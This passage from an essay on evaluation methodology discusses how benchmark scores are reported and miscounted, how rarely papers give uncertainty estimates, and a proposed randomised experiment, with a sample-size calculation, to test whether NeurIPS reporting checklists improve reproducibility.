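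As with refusals, the way crashes are counted can change a score considerably. An agent that solves 70 of 100 tasks and crashes on 10 scores 70% if the crashes count as failures and 78% if the software drops them. Masters and colleagues also re-scored saved outputs from several benchmarks under different rules. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, and on τ-bench a different grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

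A checklist requires authors to remember details such as the number of failed runs at the end of a project. If the software printed that number by default, everyone who uses it would see it, including people who never submit a paper to a conference.

Public collections of scores are even less complete than papers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the maximum length of the answer. In the 180 cases where both the model's developer and an outside group reported a result, the outside groups filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none.

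The zero for developers may leave out some settings published in technical reports, since much of the database's data comes from leaderboards and automatic converters. Someone who finds the score on a leaderboard would still have to look elsewhere for these settings.

Few results can be checked against a second source, because 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, Reuel and colleagues found that their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be noise, because Reuel and colleagues applied the 5% threshold to every benchmark and did not allow for chance.

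### How often authors report uncertainty

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The figure is approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately across the study's questions. It also covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, and papers that use a benchmark to present a new model may be better or worse. Bean and colleagues don't break the figure down by year, so readers can't tell from it whether the checklists or Miller's 2024 paper on error bars had any effect.

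They also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks had even some items chosen at random, although the usual standard error assumes a random sample.

The available evidence on companies' reports on new models consists of small comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3 with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three reports give results on versions of the same virology test. Only Google's report has labelled confidence intervals, but it omits the human expert scores that the other two include. None of the reports gives example questions.

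Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for overstating how far outsiders can verify its results, and finds similar problems in documents from OpenAI and Google. Nobody seems to have counted how many scores in such documents come with an uncertainty interval, although a survey would be easy.

NeurIPS now asks authors whether they report error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined". This question can prompt authors to add error bars, but someone has to check that they are the right ones. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model gave authors feedback on their checklist answers. In one example, the authors had said that certain figures and appendices contained error bars, and the assistant treated this statement as a sign that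 they were following the rules. A proper check would involve looking at the figures to see what the bars measure. An author who reports the spread of five runs on the same questions can truthfully answer "yes", even though the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### An experiment on checklists

To learn whether checklists improve research, a conference would have to assign them at random. It could ask authors to register a title and abstract early, then randomly divide the submissions into three groups. The first would get no checklist, and the second would require a form like the current ones. The third would require the same form, and authors would have to correct any false or missing answers before reviewers saw the paper. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the checklist's effect depends on enforcement.

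Random assignment addresses the main source of confounding by spreading careful and hurried teams evenly across the groups. Authors would need to learn their group before finishing the experiments, since a checklist received on deadline day can change only the write-up. Researchers who work together should be in the same group, because someone given a checklist for one paper might apply it to another.

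A survey should measure whether other people can reproduce the results. A team would try to reproduce random samples of papers from before and after the checklist, without knowing which group each paper belongs to. Papers without code must stay in the samples and count as failures if the team can't reproduce them, because testing only papers with code would miss any benefit from persuading more authors to share code. The samples should also include rejected papers, because the checklist might affect which papers the conference accepts.

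Suppose half the papers in the group without a checklist can be reproduced, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The number of papers they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560 papers in each group. NeurIPS published 4,035 main-track papers in 2024, enough for three groups of 384. Three groups of 1,560 would take 4,680 papers, so they would have to include rejected submissions. Rerunning hundreds of papers by hand would have been unrealistic in 2019, but AI agents have made it much easier.

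Reruns alone would miss some errors, because faulty code can produce the same wrong score every time. For papers on language models, the team should also read a sample of the outputs and try a different prompt, to see whether the main conclusion still holds. If the enforced checklist led to more successful reruns but no more conclusions that held, it would have improved only the documentation.

In 2014, NeurIPS ran a randomised experiment on its own procedures, sending 10% of its submissions to two independent groups of reviewers. According to Pineau and colleagues, the groups disagreed on 25.9% of the papers and on 57% of the list of accepted papers. Acceptance would therefore be a poor measure of whether a checklist had improved a paper.

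Medicine has had reporting checklists for much longer. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review of CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, which found more complete reporting on 22 items. This is again evidence about what authors report, not about whether their findings are correct.
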